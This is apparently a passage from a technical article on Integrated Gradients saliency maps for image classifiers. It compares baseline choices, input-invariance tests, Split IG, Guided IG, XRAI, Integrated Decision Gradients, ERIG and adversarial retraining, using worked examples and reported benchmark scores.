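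| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random baselines | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

Using more baselines improved the score on everyday photographs but worsened it on retinal images. This fits the view that the right baseline depends on the kind of image. However, the score measures agreement with people, so it can't show which maps were more faithful to the model.

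A baseline can also depend on the network. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2025), Choi, Duplessis and Belongie alter the image in a direction that makes the network unlearn its prediction, and use the altered image as the baseline. This avoids a fixed colour, but the factor $x_i - x'_i$ remains, so a pixel that the procedure leaves unchanged still scores zero.

### When the network cancels a constant

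A user can also change the baseline without noticing, by storing the images differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into a test. They trained a network on MNIST digits with brightness from 0 to 1 and reached 98.3% accuracy. Then they added a constant $m$ to every image and built another network that cancels it. If a unit in the original's first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, the corresponding unit in the new network has the bias $b - w^\top m$, so

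$$w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b .$$

The two networks have the same weights, and they produce the same gradients and output for each pair of corresponding images. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should therefore produce the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

A two-pixel example shows how IG can fail. Let $s$ be a pixel on the white stroke of a digit and $b$ a background pixel. The original network computes $2s - b$, so it outputs 2 for $s = 1$ and $b = 0$. Subtracting 1 from both pixel values gives $s = 0$ and $b = -1$. A new network that computes $2s - b + 1$ also outputs 2 for these shifted values.

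| Network | Baseline | IG, stroke | IG, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 for both pixels | 2 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0 for both pixels | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted | −1 for both pixels | 2 | 0 |

After the shift, 0 stands for white instead of black, so IG with a baseline of zeros gives the stroke no attribution. A baseline set to the darkest value in the dataset shifts with the data, so the map doesn't change. Kindermans and colleagues also found on MNIST that IG failed with the zero baseline and passed with the black one.

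IG failed with both baselines when the constant added to every image was a picture. Adding a checkerboard made a checkerboard appear in the maps. The researchers also drew a cat and calculated a constant that would make gradient times input show the cat for one chosen digit, limiting the constant to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat also appeared in IG's explanation for a digit. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had passed the simpler test with a uniform shift because they don't multiply by the input.

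These failures do not break IG's implementation invariance, because the two networks are different functions that give different outputs for the same input. IG would pass every version of the test if the user also added the constant to the baseline, because neither the differences $x_i - x'_i$ nor the gradients along the line would change. The network that cancels the cat subtracts it from every input, including a plain black baseline. The cat's pixels therefore do contribute to the difference between the outputs for that baseline and for the digit, so IG's attributions are correct, although nobody would want that difference explained.

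Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data would undo this particular shift, but that this kind of fix may not work for other transformations. A person would notice a cat in the map of a digit, but a similar distortion in a map for sound or text would be much harder to spot.

### What happens along the path

Even with a sensible baseline, IG collects gradients from images the network never saw in training. Blends of a photograph with a black baseline are dim, and blends with noise or another photograph look even stranger. Sturmfels and colleagues observe that IG shares this problem with removal tests, which also rely on the network's behaviour on unnatural images.

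Saturation is also a problem along the path, because the line usually crosses the flat region around the image and IG weights every point on the line equally. To measure the effect, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the line at the first point where the raw class score has made 90% of its total change, then computed attributions for each part separately. The two partial maps add up to the ordinary IG map.

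They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and a baseline of zeros, which is grey once the images are normalised. To compare the sizes of the two partial maps, they treated each map as a vector and computed its length. They also ran a removal test that measures the area between two curves, one for removing the highest-ranked pixels first and one for removing the lowest-ranked first. A larger area is better, and 0 means the order makes no difference.

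| Network | Part of the line before the split | Size of late map relative to early map | Removal score, early map | Removal score, late map | Removal score, full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

For Inception-v3, the last 72% of the line accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but the map for that part is about two and a half times as large as the map for the first 28%. Completeness allows this because positive and negative attributions cancel. If the later part adds 3.1 to one pixel's attribution and −3 to another's, the output rises by 0.1, but both pixels stand out in the map. The full IG map is also more similar to the later map (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the early one (0.63).

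Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which changes only the limits of the integral so that it covers just the early part of the path. Split IG improved the removal score, and its maps changed less than full IG maps when the researchers added slight noise to the images. The late maps still have some value, since their removal scores are above 0.

Because Split IG uses only the early part of the line, where the photograph is faint, its map leaves out how the network responds to the photograph at full strength. The map suits a user who wants to know how the score arose on the way from the baseline, but not one who wants to know how small changes to the full-strength photograph would affect the score.

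### Guided IG: a different path

Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute the noise to gradients that point away from the line. The gradient can be large even where the output hardly changes along the line, because nearby images off the line may have very different scores. Gradients at neighbouring points tend to be similar, so the noise accumulates along the line instead of cancelling out as it would if the gradients pointed in random directions.

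Guided IG therefore builds its path step by step. At each step, it moves only the tenth of the unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives towards their values in the photograph, leaving pixels with large derivatives until later. The attributions still add up to the change in output, but the path now depends on the network.

Guided IG moves the features with the smallest derivatives first, and this order can give zero attribution to a feature that the output depends on. An example is $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 0.1x_1$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). At the baseline, the derivative is 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first. Its derivative stays at 0 throughout the move, so it gets no attribution. Then $x_1$ moves and gets the whole 1.1. Yet setting $x_2$ back to 0 in the input would lower the output from 1.1 to 0.1. Ordinary IG gives 0.6 to $x_1$ and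 0.5 to $x_2$.

Anchors reduce this problem by forcing the path back to the straight line at evenly spaced points. With one anchor halfway, $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0.25. Kapishnikov and colleagues recommend 20 anchors by default. The table gives the localisation scores they report with a black baseline.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
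| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| XRAI on IG | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |

Guided IG without anchors did better on ordinary photographs than the version with 20 anchors, but it scored below the edge detector on retinal images. The version with 20 anchors beat IG on all three datasets.

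They also report gains on the Softmax Information Curve (SIC), an insertion test that restores the highlighted regions and measures how quickly the class score recovers. For Inception on ImageNet, IG scored 0.499 and Guided IG with 20 anchors scored 0.546. Researchers from the same group introduced this test in an earlier paper, but others have since used it.

"Guided Integrated Gradients" also introduces a test that adds up each pixel's attributions over the three legs of a closed path, from a photograph to two random points and back. It argues that the correct total is zero for every pixel, since the path ends where it began. Guided IG's average squared error was about a quarter of IG's for Inception. But a method that divided each change in output equally among all pixels would have no error, because the changes around a closed path add up to zero. Such a method wouldn't show which pixels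 matter, so the test can't establish that Guided IG's maps are more faithful.

### Adding up scores within regions

XRAI calculates IG attributions in the usual way, then divides the photograph into segments and combines the attributions within each. This can make positive and negative noise cancel out, as blurring did in the grids of Rao and colleagues.

XRAI raised IG's localisation score on both sets of everyday photographs but lowered it on retinas, where the lesions are small. On the SIC test, which comes from the same paper as XRAI, the method raised IG's score for Inception from 0.499 to 0.736, almost the same as Grad-CAM's 0.739. Some of the gain in localisation may come from the segments, because their outlines follow the objects in the picture whatever the network has learned. Song and colleagues found that removal tests also give higher scores to solid regions.

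### Reweighting the gradients

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, keep the straight line but give more weight to the points where the output changes quickly:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

The second factor is how fast the output changes along the line. It is zero on any stretch where the output is constant, so that stretch adds nothing to the map. They also take more samples where the output rises.

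The method came first in all twelve comparisons, which covered three networks and four metrics (insertion, deletion, SIC and a version of SIC that counts correct labels) on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The results for ResNet101 follow.

| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | SIC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.498 | 0.181 | 0.498 |
| Split IG | 0.535 | 0.148 | 0.522 |
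| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 | 0.559 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.592 | 0.108 | 0.638 |

Part of the gain comes from the sampling. In a smaller comparison on the same network, the new weights alone lowered the deletion score from 0.167 to 0.135, and adding the new sampling lowered it to 0.110. All the tests remove or restore pixels, so they don't show whether the method would do better on a planted cue or a network with random weights.

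Walker and colleagues say that their method keeps IG's axioms for outputs that never fall along the path, but it generally loses completeness, because the scores add up to $\int_0^1 (dF/d\alpha)^2\, d\alpha$ rather than to the change in output. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, $dF/d\alpha$ is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2, although the output rises by only 1. If the output falls, even the sign can be wrong. For $F(x) = -x$, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, IG gives −1 and the new method gives +1. The ranking may still be useful, but the scores are no longer shares of the output.

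Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change the weights in another way. At each step $k$ along the line, their method (ERIG) divides the change in output among the pixels:

$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\big[F(x^{(k)}) - F(x^{(k-1)})\big], \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} .$$

$g_i$ is the pixel's derivative at that step, and the setting $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads credit. The weights at each step add to 1, so the method is complete. It also drops the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black pixel can get credit even when the baseline is black.

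But ERIG also gives credit to pixels whose derivative is zero. Suppose a network takes inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ but returns only $x_1$, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. With $\tau = 3$, the setting Myana and colleagues recommend, $x_1$ gets $e^{1/3}/(e^{1/3} + 1) \approx 0.58$ and $x_2$ gets 0.42. IG would give them 1 and 0. ERIG therefore violates the part of the sensitivity axiom that kept IG's maps from marking disconnected photographs.

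The evidence for ERIG differs by test:

- On insertion and deletion tests with six ImageNet networks, it led the next-best method by only 0.44% on average. It often beat plain IG clearly: on ResNet101, its insertion score was 0.489 against IG's 0.395. But an earlier method that weights pixels directly by their squared gradients had already reached 0.492.
- On agreement with outlines of the objects, it led the next-best method by about 28%.
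- On stability under small changes to the image, it led by a factor of about 55 on average. Two of the three stability measures do not adjust for the size of the scores, so a method with smaller scores has an advantage. ERIG also led on the third, which does adjust.
- On noise, it led by several orders of magnitude. Myana and colleagues adapted these measures themselves from tools that estimate noise in photographs.

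Stability and low noise are weak evidence of faithfulness. A map that gave every pixel the same score would have no noise and would change only as much as the model's output did. In the ERIG experiments, the noise score kept improving as $\tau$ grew and the weights became more equal, but removal and localisation scores got worse beyond a certain point. The ERIG paper warns that less noise and greater stability don't guarantee a faithful map. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with known parts, ERIG led on two measures but not on correctness, where it was within 1.5% of the best method.

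### Retraining the network

All these methods try to draw a better map of a given network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) change the network instead. They use adversarial training, which looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error and trains the network on the altered image. They also insert a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. A smoother network should have smoother gradients, and so more stable maps.

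The table compares three networks on each dataset. ImageNette is the ten-class subset of ImageNet that Woerl and colleagues used. The faithfulness score comes from ROAD, the removal test that does not retrain the network, and higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Measure | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
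| | ROAD score of IG | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | ROAD score of IG | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | ROAD score of IG | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The retrained networks' maps concentrated attribution on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to the images. IG's ROAD score rose on two datasets and fell on Fashion MNIST. Adversarial training also had the side effect of making the maps change more relative to the change in the network's output. The blur reduced this effect but did not remove it.

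Retraining does not make IG more faithful to the original network. If a developer retrains a classifier and gets a clear map of a dog's ears, the map describes the new classifier, which may rely on different features than the old one. Comparing ROAD scores across the networks has the same problem, because each score depends on how its own network reacts to missing pixels. Retraining is useful only to someone willing to deploy the new network and accept its lower accuracy, a drop of almost 30 percentage points on ImageNette.

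Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 for the normal networks and 3.14 for the blurred ones, although the normal networks were about ten percentage points more accurate. The students saw plain gradient maps, not IG maps, and their ratings measure only how convincing the maps were.

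### IG on hidden units

Researchers also apply IG to the units inside a network. They replace the image in the formula with one layer's activations for the input of interest, and the baseline with that layer's activations for a comparison input.

Ablation can check IG scores directly by setting one unit's activation to its comparison value, leaving the other units alone, and running the rest of the network. Some researchers report that IG closely agrees with ablation, mostly in language models. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper on language models by Marks, Rager and colleagues, used IG to estimate the effects of ablating internal features because it was more accurate than an estimate from a single gradient.

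What the agreement between scores and ablation effects shows depends on the path. If the calculation moves one unit and keeps the others at their actual values, completeness makes that unit's score equal to the effect of ablating it, apart from numerical error, so agreement only confirms that the program works. If all units in the layer move together, the score can differ from the ablation effect, as in the "or" and "and" models. Close agreement then suggests that the units interact little over the range tested.

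We can't assume the same for pixels. A photograph contains far more redundancy, and a network has to combine many pixels before it can recognise anything. Language researchers can often take the comparison activations from a similar sentence with one word changed, but a photograph rarely has such a counterpart and usually gets a black baseline. We also can't tell from a correct score for a hidden unit which part of the image activated it. The results do show that IG can predict the effects of interventions when the parts interact little and the baseline matches the intervention. To test whether this holds for an image classifier, researchers would have to set regions of the photograph to their baseline values one at a time and compare each change in output with the region's total IG score.
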